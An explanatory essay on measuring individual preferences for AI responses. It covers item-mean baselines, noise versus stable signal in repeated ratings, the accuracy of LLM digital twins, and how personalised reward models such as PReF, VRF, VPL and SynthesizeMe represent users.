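Accuracy changes only when information reverses a predicted choice. In the invented population, learning that someone belongs to group 1 raises the probability that they will choose $a$ from 70% to 82%. The prediction was already $a$, so accuracy for group 1 stays the same.

Personal information can leave accuracy unchanged for the entire population. Suppose half of people choose $a$ over another response 95% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time. The best prediction is $a$ for everybody, and it is right 77.5% of the time whether or not the model can tell the two halves apart. But the first half strongly prefers $a$ and the second half is close to indifferent, which would be useful to know when choosing between $a$ and a third response.

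The penalty that developers use to train reward models does reflect such differences, because it depends on the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Distinguishing the two halves lowers the average penalty from 0.53 to 0.44.

| Information | Accuracy | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 70% | 0.611 |
| Group | 81.2% | 0.482 |
| Person's type | 90% | 0.325 |

Learning a person's group raises accuracy by 11.2 points, and then learning their type raises it by another 8.8. However, learning the type reduces the penalty more than learning the group does (0.157 against 0.129).

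This kind of score depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the group model assigned 99% probability to every prediction, its accuracy would still be 81.2%, but its average penalty would be 0.87, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to each option in every pair. An evaluator who sees only the penalty might conclude that such a model had learned nothing, so it makes sense to report accuracy too, or to correct the model's overall confidence on separate data first.

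Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use the penalty to measure how much different kinds of information reveal about a person. They trained separate copies of one language model to predict people's ratings, gave each copy a different kind of information about those people, and tested the copies on new people. They define usable information as the fall in the penalty compared with a copy that had no information about the person. Examples of the person's earlier ratings contained the most usable information. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a great deal.

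Sorensen and colleagues also show that the boundary between group and individual accuracy depends on how researchers group people. They sorted people by which of several written descriptions of values best predicted their earlier ratings. On the political survey and a set of toxicity ratings, eight such groups predicted new ratings about as well as a separate description for each person, and better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. A model that beats a baseline of age and sex may therefore do so only because it groups people better.

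### When every user writes their own prompts

The item-mean baseline requires several people to judge the same response, but people who use an assistant write their own prompts and see different responses. Each response then has only one rating, as in PRISM, so researchers cannot separate the response's general quality from the group's taste, the person's taste and noise.

The usual substitute for the missing item mean is a pooled model's prediction. Write $\hat m_i$ for its estimate of $m_i$. After also subtracting the grand mean and the person's elevation, what remains is

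$$x_{oi} - \mu - e_o - \hat m_i = (m_i - \hat m_i) + \gamma_{gi} + \delta_{oi} + \varepsilon_{oi}$$

The first term on the right is the pooled model's error, which can be mistaken for personal taste. Suppose a user mostly asks for recipes, and the pooled model hasn't learned that people like recipes to be short. A personalised model will learn that this user likes short responses and will predict the user's choices better, even though everyone who asks for recipes wants short ones. A better pooled model would predict those choices just as well without knowing who the user is.

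The error can also run in the other direction. Kirk and colleagues noted in *PRISM-X* that the wording of a prompt can reveal some of the user's preferences. If a pooled model picks these up, they become part of $\hat m_i$, and the evaluation counts them as knowledge of the average person. So a personalised model's advantage over a pooled one can overstate or understate its knowledge of individuals.

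PRISM offers a partial way around the problem, because its participants rated many of the same models, though not the same responses. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models. Chen and colleagues used half of the participants to estimate how factual, creative or helpful people found each model's responses on average, and applied these averages to the other half. The averages don't depend on the target person, but they can't show when a generally good model gave a poor reply.

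### When many people judge the same responses

In a crossed design, the same people judge the same items, so the people-by-items table is full and item means can be computed directly. Most preference datasets are only partly crossed. MultiPref has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. After setting aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or none, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and about 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

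A few annotators per pair can reveal disagreement, but they are too few for a good item-mean baseline. The average has to exclude the target person's own answer, since that is what the baseline is supposed to predict. That leaves three other people per pair in MultiPref. In the invented population, where 70% of choices favor $a$, a majority of three people favors $b$ more than a fifth of the time. Predicting the target's choice from that majority is right only 61.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a baseline that uses the true average. With nine other people, accuracy is 66.0%. A personalised model could beat the three-person or nine-person baseline without any information about individuals, just by learning the average from more data.

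Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected much more overlapping data for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Their Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In a separate survey, 15,000 people each saw 20 prompts from a fixed set of 60, so about 5,000 people judged each prompt. With that many people per prompt, the error in the item means is negligible.

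With crossed data, researchers can also check how well a model predicts judgments of the items people disagree about most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that one reward model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.25 over 500 comparisons, but at only 0.11 over the 325 with the most disagreement. Some decline is likely even for a good model of the average, because the average is less certain when people disagree more.

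Using shared prompts doesn't guarantee measurable individual differences. If two responses are nearly the same, a person's reactions to them will be too, and $\delta_{oa} - \delta_{ob}$ will be close to zero however unusual the person's tastes are. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four responses to an everyday prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. When they asked for four responses together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A low estimate of the individual component can therefore mean that people want similar things, or that the responses were too similar to show how their tastes differ.

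Crossed designs are less realistic, since people may care little about prompts that someone else wrote. A model can learn about individuals without overlapping data, which Sorensen and colleagues count as an advantage of predicting one person at a time, but researchers need the overlap to check what the model has learned. Community Alignment combines the two approaches by having each person judge responses to both set prompts and their own. Researchers can compare a pooled model's predictions with the real item means on the set prompts to estimate how large its errors are before using it as the baseline for the prompts people wrote themselves.

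## How much of a person's difference from the average is stable, and how much language models recover

Dev rated Response 1 three points below the average. He may really dislike it, or he may have been in a bad mood that day. Researchers can't tell which from one rating, so they have to ask the same people the same questions again.

### Separating stable signal from noise

Suppose four people answer one question twice, a month apart. The table shows how far each answer was from that day's average.

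| | First answer | Second answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | +3 | +1 | 3 |
| Omar | +1 | +3 | 3 |
| Kate | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Paul | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Each departure is the sum of a stable part, which is the same on both days, and noise, which isn't. If the noise on one day is unrelated to the noise on the other, the two sets of answers vary together only because of the stable part, so the average product of the two departures (their covariance) estimates the stable part's variance. Here that estimate is 3. The departures have a variance of 5 on each day, so the remaining 2 is noise and the stable share is 60%, which is also the correlation between the two sets of answers.

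The stable share caps the variance that any predictor can explain. Even someone who knew each person's stable part exactly would miss the noise, and so would explain only 60% of the variance here. Less informed predictors explain proportionally less. If $\rho$ is the stable share and $R^2_{\text{stable}}$ is the squared correlation between the predictions and the stable part, then the squared correlation with the actual answers is

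$$R^2 = \rho \, R^2_{\text{stable}}$$

A person's own earlier answer falls short of the cap because it also contains noise. In the example, it correlates 0.6 with the later answer, so it explains 36% of the later answer's variance.

Generalizability theory extends this reasoning to many people, items and occasions at once. The researcher collects answers that vary in all three ways and fits a model that estimates how much variance comes from each source. With several items, the stable part of a departure splits in two. For person $o$, item $i$ and occasion $t$,

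$$x_{oit} - \bar x_{it} = e_o + p_{oi} + n_{oit}$$

Here $e_o$ is the person signal, a general tendency to answer high or low, and $n_{oit}$ is noise. The person-by-item signal $p_{oi}$ is the person's stable reaction to that item, the sum of the group and individual deviations ($\gamma_{gi} + \delta_{oi}$). Of the two signals, only $p_{oi}$ affects which of two responses someone prefers, because $e_o$ is the same for both responses and cancels.

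This method counts an answer as stable if the person repeats it, even from memory, and counts a genuine change of mind as noise.

### Three levels of fidelity

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn and colleagues apply the method to language models that answer questions in place of real people, and distinguish three kinds of fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each item to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions for each item to have the same spread and shape as the human answers. Individual fidelity requires each person's predicted difference from the item mean to match their actual difference. A model that produced exactly the right set of answers but assigned them to the wrong people would have the first two kinds but not the third.

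Researchers seldom test how well language models match individual people. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only item means and another 11 checked distributions but not individuals.

When information about people is imperfect, Cronbach's rule implies that the most accurate predictions for individuals vary less than their real answers. Stretching the predictions to match the full spread would make a simulated population more realistic but make the predictions about each person less accurate. A researcher who wants to simulate a population may therefore need different predictions from one who wants to know what a particular person thinks.

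### A test against the item mean

Ahn and colleagues tested models on four sets of human answers. The first comes from *Twin-2K-500*, in which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and built digital twins of them. The second comes from 19 new studies that Peng and colleagues ran with people from the same pool. The third is a survey about the 2016 American election, and the fourth is SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments. For SocSci210, Ahn and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on 170 of the experiments and scored it on the other 40.

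The baseline predicts that each person will give the average of other participants' answers to the same item. The accuracy measures differ somewhat between rows of the table, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item means' accuracy | Variance in departures explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
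| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item means were more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which aren't available for a new question. A model can also lose to the baseline by misjudging the item means, even if it partly predicts how individuals differ from them. In Peng's studies, GPT-4.1's average prediction for an item was typically 8.6 points from the average human answer on a 100-point scale.

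The last column removes that problem. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each item's human average from both the real answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between what was left. Subtracting the model's own item averages from its predictions instead would give GPT-4.1 a slightly higher figure, 5.7%. Either way, the models explained little of how people differ. The oldest model, GPT-3, has the highest figure, but that figure comes from only four attitude questions in a political survey.

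### What the models miss

Noise limits how much of the variance in people's departures from the average any model can explain. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of the questions again, typically about four weeks later, so this limit can be estimated. On the 49 questions that Ahn and colleagues could use, 61.2% of the variance in departures from the item means was stable and 38.8% was noise. The model explained 5.3% of the variance, which is about 9% of what a perfect predictor could explain.

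Of the 61.2 points of stable variance, 6.4 are person signal, which is a person's tendency to answer high or low overall, and 54.8 are person-by-item signal, which is how unusually they answered particular questions. The person-by-item signal is the part that matters for preferences between AI responses, but the model recovered only about a tenth of it, compared with about a third of the person signal.

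The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never received, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They can't recover all of it because they also contain noise. Once the person's general tendency is removed, about 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, of what remains in an earlier answer is signal, which is close to the measured 58%. (The other 1.3 points of noise come from changes in people's general tendency.) If the noise is independent each time, averaging three earlier answers would recover about 81%.

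The model did much better on questions about participants' own support for policies than on other questions. Its predictions accounted for 13.4 points of the variance in departures on the ten policy questions, but 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside that task, although people's answers to those contained almost as much stable person-by-item signal. The personas may have contained political information that helped with the policy questions and little that was relevant to the others. Alternatively, the model may have failed to apply the rest of the information to the other questions.

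Ahn and colleagues can't settle which explanation is right, but they ran a ridge regression (a standard statistical method) on the same personal records. It explained 15.4% of the variance in departures in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the language models, and 9.0% in Peng's studies, compared with 4.4%. The records therefore contained useful information that the language models didn't use. However, the regression had a large advantage because it learned from other participants how each record relates to answers on the target question. It still explained only a quarter of the maximum in Twin-2K-500. The rest may be missing from the records, or a more flexible method might find it.

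Some of a person's stable differences from the average may be impossible to infer from anything else about them. Someone can give the same unusual answer every month even if it is unrelated to their other answers. A personalised model needs patterns that carry over from one item to another, and repeated answers to the same item don't show whether such patterns exist.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found such a pattern in another kind of judgment. Each person rated 30 emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions. When the researchers randomly split each person's scenarios into halves, the person's departures from other people's ratings were similar in both, so much of the disagreement was consistent across scenarios. A user's choices between AI responses may also have more in common than a personality test and a question about probability do, so the one-tenth figure from survey questions doesn't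 tell us how well a personalised reward model could do.

### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

In Peng's studies, GPT-4.1 explained more of the variance in people's departures from the average when it received more information about them. It explained 0.10% with no information about the person, 2.19% with demographic facts, and 4.44% with the full record of over 500 answers.

Much of the improvement on particular questions came from demographics. The model recovered 0.21 points of person-by-item signal with no information about the person, 3.11 with demographics alone, and 4.31 with the full record. Demographics alone therefore recovered nearly three quarters as much as the full record, which supports Peng's conclusion that twins rely heavily on demographic tendencies. The full record also added 1.55 points of person signal that demographics hadn't provided.

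In Peng's studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models explained less than GPT-4.1 did, between 2.19% and 3.44%. These models are no longer the strongest available, but Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, got similar results when they repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Average accuracy was 67.8–72.0%, but most correlations across people on a single question were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

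Relevance mattered more in a further experiment by Zhang and Ma, in which models predicted a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from different sets of facts about that person. Facts closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the complete set, and occasionally better, while demographics alone worked worse.

Developers might instead fine-tune a model on human answers, which means training it further to answer more like people do. In Peng's studies, this increased the predictions' spread on a typical item from 63% of the real spread to 93%, but the person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. The signal recovered by a fine-tuned model from Toubia and colleagues also fell, from 5.67 points to 0.52. In Cronbach's terms, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 increased the spread and reduced the correlation, and both changes make errors larger. Anyone who judged the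 model by how varied its answers were would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.

Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model also followed instructions less well, so these two cases don't show that fine-tuning must fail. Results from the SocSci210 model suggest that the choice of test questions matters. One version explained 7.57% of the variance in departures on the experiments in its training data, but only 0.73% on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which was not fine-tuned on either set, explained 1.50% and 1.77% respectively. The training taught the model something about who gives which answer to those questions, but that knowledge didn't transfer to the new experiments.

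### Why other studies report much higher figures

Toubia and colleagues compared the accuracy of digital twins with people's own consistency and got an encouraging result. They scored yes-or-no answers as right or wrong and gave numerical answers partial credit based on how close they were to the participant's actual answer. When participants answered the test questions again, their new answers matched their old ones with an average accuracy of 81.7%. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which is 88% of the participants' own.

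Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, call this "normalized" accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the calculation, the twins reached 89.0% of the participants' consistency, but the item means reached 92.6%. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show that the twins captured 88% of what there is to know about a person.

Peng and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about twins of the same people because they looked at correlations across people, which averaged only 0.197. Predicting the item mean for everybody produces no such correlation, so this statistic measures only how well the predictions tell people apart. The two studies are compatible because the twins' answers were usually fairly close to the truth but poorly predicted how people differed from one another.

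The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and asked it to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. It chose the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their answers 81.25% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the first rate divided by the second.

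Unlike the original study, a November 2026 revision reports how accurate it would be to always predict the most common answer. The revision also uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
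| Person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Giving everybody the most common answer already achieves 75% of people's own consistency, so a normalised score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But unlike the models in Ahn's reanalysis, these models clearly beat the baseline. The interview closed half of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, and adding survey answers closed two thirds of it. (Since a person's earlier answer is itself noisy, the best possible accuracy would be higher than 79.5%, and these fractions are somewhat generous.)

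Park and colleagues also repeated a test on which Peng's twins had done badly. A model given only a person's demographics matched the answers of a model with no information 75% of the time and the person's real answers 61% of the time. A model given interviews and surveys matched the person more often (73%) than it matched the model with no information (64%).

The information about each person seems to matter more to this success than the newer model does, because GPT-4o did about as well with the interviews. The researchers estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, the model can infer that someone who mentions being a full-time student has no supervisor at work. The survey answers helped most on attitudes, where the model could predict an answer from other answers on similar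 subjects. This fits the results in Twin-2K-500, where the model did far better on policies than on most other questions.

The advantage disappeared where that link was weaker. Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The models' error was 0.27 to 0.29, regardless of what information they were given about the person. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for a better prediction.

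Fine-tuning also worked in this study. Park and colleagues trained an open model on participants' interviews and survey answers, and it reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey. The training data included other people's answers to the same survey questions, much as in the experiments where the SocSci210 model did well.

A shorter interview might be enough for many purposes. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

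### People who change their minds about AI responses

There is less evidence on how consistently people judge AI responses. When ten people repeated their comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The scale included "about the same", so some of the preferences that weren't repeated may have become ties rather than reversals. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and tested their reward model only on the clear ones.

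Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings of AI responses aren't preferences. They draw on research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were hardly related.

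Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in PRISM, where some participants had by chance rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They interpret the first person's ratings as a non-attitude and the second's as a "constructed preference", formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral answer can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

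They classified 44 such cases, in which the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These figures don't measure how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only cases with a difference of at least 15 points. People are also most likely to see an identical exchange twice when it is short and generic, such as a greeting, and few people care how a chatbot words those. Some of the variation may not harm a reward model. If a participant shifted all their ratings up or down from one conversation to the next, the shift would cancel out when the model compares responses within the same conversation.

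In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

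The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive judgments. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the same correlation could arise even if everyone were equally careful. Filtering could then remove people with lenient views along with careless ones, and the researchers haven't shown that it produces better reward models.

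Ratings can be consistent without being valid measurements. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings that differ from those of someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". A study that relies on repeated ratings would count this difference as stable signal, although the two annotators may be answering different questions.

Sometimes a rater's judgments shift in a consistent direction. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated some of the images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers concluded that the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. A model trained only on the earlier ratings would not reflect that change.

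### People who don't notice what they chose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested more directly how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. On four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the other response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

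Wu's swap experiment shows that people's explanations can be poor evidence of why they chose something. It is weaker evidence that the choices were random. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text, and some of those who missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Measuring noise would require asking participants to choose again, which Wu didn't do.

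Developers might overlook noise in recorded preferences because it can have little effect on a reward model's pairwise accuracy. In a further experiment, Wu reversed some of the preferences before training reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model, when about 33% were wrong.

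The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. If 73% of people prefer $a$, the fitted reward gap is about 1. Reversing a random tenth of their choices lowers the share for $a$ to 68.4% and the gap to 0.77. The model still ranks $a$ first, so pairwise accuracy on this pair doesn't change. This kind of noise affects a personalised model more, because it may have only a few choices from each user and could treat an accidental choice as a real preference.

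### How much disagreement about AI responses is noise

When two people disagree about a pair of responses, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have made a choice that they wouldn't repeat. Comparing people with themselves can separate the two. As before, let $p(h)$ be the probability that person $h$ prefers response $a$, and $\bar p$ its average over people. If the choices are independent, someone who judges the pair twice agrees with themselves with probability $p(h)^2 + (1-p(h))^2$. Two people picked at random agree with probability $\bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2$. Averaging the first expression over people and subtracting the second gives

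$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(p(h)\big)$$

The difference is zero when everyone has the same $p(h)$, however often they disagree. In the earlier population of $a$-types and $b$-types, two people disagree with each other 42% of the time, and one person judging twice disagrees with themselves 18% of the time. By this measure, noise accounts for 18/42, or 43%, of the apparent differences between people.

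The calculation needs the rates at which people agree with each other and with their own earlier answers on the same pairs of responses, and none of these studies of AI feedback provides both. The InstructGPT labelers disagreed with each other on 27.4% of pairs. Noise would account for 55% of that disagreement if they changed their own answers on 15% of pairs, and for 91% if they changed them on 25%, which would leave a personalised model very little to learn. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't supply the missing rate, because those participants judged responses to their own prompts, some of which drew on their personal memories.

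People are less consistent when their preference is slight, which suggests that noise makes up more of the disagreement when two responses are nearly equal than when they differ in ways people care about. The 38.8% noise share in Twin-2K-500 is therefore only a rough guide to the share in AI feedback. Developers could measure the share in their own data with fairly little extra labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, and if several people judged that subset, developers could calculate how often people agree with themselves and with each other.

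## How personalised reward models represent a person

A personalised reward model usually has to infer someone's taste from a handful of choices, some of which the person wouldn't make again. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from two collections of real chatbot users. The median user had judged 7 pairs of responses in one collection and 22 in the other. That is too little data to teach a model everything about a person, so most designs learn from many people what tastes can look like, and use a person's own choices only to estimate where that person fits among those tastes.

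### A weighted sum of shared reward functions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, represent a person by a short list of weights. Their method, PReF, scores every response on several base reward functions, which are the same for everyone. The reward that person $o$ gets from response $i$ is the weighted sum

$$r_{oi} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{oj}\,\phi_{ij}$$

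where $\phi_{ij}$ is the response's score on base function $j$ and $\lambda_{oj}$ is how much the person cares about it. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the gap between two rewards into the probability of a choice.

Suppose there are two base functions, concision and warmth. Hana's weights are 0.8 and 0.4, Luis's are 0.2 and 1.2, and the average person's are 0.5 and 0.8.

| | Concision | Warmth | Hana's reward | Luis's reward | Reward with average weights |
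|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Response b | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| **Chance of choosing a** | | | 77% | 31% | 55% |

Hana's reward gap of 1.2 splits into the components from earlier sections. The average weights give a gap of 0.2, and her departure from them (+0.3 for concision, −0.4 for warmth) adds 1.0. If she belonged to a group with known average weights, that 1.0 would split into a group part and an individual part. PReF can therefore represent the average, group and individual components, but only for tastes that can be expressed as weights on the base functions. If Hana dislikes one particular joke for reasons unrelated to concision or warmth, no choice of weights can represent that dislike.

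PReF estimates the base functions and the weights together from a table of people's choices, so no one has to specify the functions in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to label the estimated functions, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Using more than about six base functions brought little further improvement.

This kind of training needs several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM doesn't have such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgments by language models imitating its participants, which gave 50 judgments per prompt. Their other dataset was entirely simulated, with 84 users each defined by two traits, such as a preference for short answers. Most of their results therefore concern simulated people, who are probably more consistent than real ones.

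In another test of PReF, 28 volunteers each chose between two responses to 30 prompts. PReF learned a volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the last 15 prompts, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%), but this doesn't show that the adaptation had to be personal. If most people want shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, they would also prefer answers shortened in the same way for everyone. Adapting some answers with the average weights, or with another volunteer's, would have tested whether personal weights mattered.

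### Staying near the average when data are scarce

Cronbach's rule says that predictions should differ between people only as far as the predictor's knowledge justifies. The same logic tells a personalised model how far to trust a few choices. Suppose a weight varies between people with variance $\sigma^2$ around an average of $\bar\lambda$. An estimate $\hat\lambda$ based only on the person's own $n$ choices has an error variance of $v/n$. If the errors are unrelated to the true weights, the best estimate moves only part of the way from the average:

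$$\bar\lambda + w(\hat\lambda - \bar\lambda), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v/n}$$

The correlation $r$ between $\hat\lambda$ and the true weight is the square root of $w$, and the adjusted estimates have a spread of exactly $r\sigma$, as Cronbach's rule requires. The table shows results for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $v = 10$. Using the average weight for everybody gives an error of 1.

| Choices | Share of the way from the average ($w$) | Error from own choices alone | Error of the adjusted estimate |
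|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With five choices from a person, an estimate based only on those choices does twice as badly as one based only on other people's data. By 100 choices, adding other people's data makes little difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's answers. The separate model needed about 25 times as many answers to perform equally well. Much of PReF's advantage probably comes from having only a few weights to learn for a new user, since the base functions are already known. PReF also selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain for each question, and 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

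But PReF does not fully follow Cronbach's rule. It penalises large weights, which shrinks a new user's weights toward zero instead of toward the average user's. Suppose Hana's only recorded choice is $a$ over $b$. Response $a$ has 2 points more concision and 1 point less warmth, so her fitted weights are proportional to 2 and −1. The negative weight implies that she dislikes warmth, although both she and the average person like it. A stronger penalty would shrink both weights but keep their ratio, so every predicted choice would stay the same. Shrinking toward the average weights would instead give about 0.7 and 0.7, which is closer to her real weights than the average is.

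This could help explain a result in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). On one set of simulated users, PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data, but only 81.1% of choices by new users. A pooled model predicted 90.5% of the new users' choices. The paper's own method, VRF, also uses weighted sums, but it tracks the uncertainty in its estimates for each user and pulls them toward patterns that many users share. It predicted 95.1% of the new users' choices.

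Those simulated users were supposed to be very diverse, yet a model that didn't distinguish between them predicted nine in ten of their choices correctly. Real people in PRISM were much harder to predict. The pooled model scored 60.1% and VRF 61.8%. VRF's lead over the strongest competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one past choice from each new user. One choice reveals very little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from a better default prediction.

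VRF improved the predicted probabilities more clearly. The pooled model was right 60% of the time on PRISM, but it was so overconfident that its average log loss was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving each response in every pair a 50% chance. VRF lowered the loss to 0.635, but partly by making less confident predictions, which doesn't require knowing anything about the user. Correcting the pooled model's overconfidence before comparing it with VRF would show how much of the improvement came from personal information.

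### Embeddings that a model can ignore

A user embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network learns as a summary of a person. PReF's weights are a simple example, and so are the codes that Kirk and colleagues learned for PRISM participants. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder network to turn a user's past choices into an embedding and a decoder network to score a response given that embedding. The decoder can learn to combine the embedding and the response in ways other than a weighted sum.

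During training, a penalty keeps all the embeddings close to a common distribution centred on zero. A user whose choices reveal little gets an embedding near the centre, so the decoder predicts roughly what a typical user would choose. This pulls predictions toward the average, in line with Cronbach's rule, but the pull can be too strong. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL sometimes gives every user the same embedding. The decoder then makes no use of the embedding, and the model predicts the same judgments for everyone, as a pooled model does.

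They checked whether the encoder had collapsed by reversing every choice in a user's history, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste. A working encoder produced embeddings for the two histories that pointed in roughly opposite directions, while a collapsed encoder produced the same embedding for both.

In one of Kim and Kim's tests, four types of simulated user chose responses by GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. VPL collapsed at every setting they tried. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for the pooled model. They then trained the encoder to give mirrored embeddings for reversed histories, which raised accuracy to 62.2%.

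An embedding can avoid collapse, varying from user to user, without improving the predictions. With only two user types, 91% of the numbers in VPL's embedding varied between users, but VPL's accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model.

All users of a given type in these tests have the same taste, so the improvement is in group-based accuracy, for groups that the model had to infer. Testing whether the model captures individual differences within a type would require other data.

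### Personas written from past choices

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, describes the user in words. First, a language model looks at pairs of responses that the user has already judged, guesses which one the user preferred, and explains why. The method discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this process ten times on different samples of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it had held back. Next, the language model condenses those explanations into a short persona, and the method selects the past choices that work best as examples. A language model then uses the persona and examples to predict which of two new responses the user will prefer.

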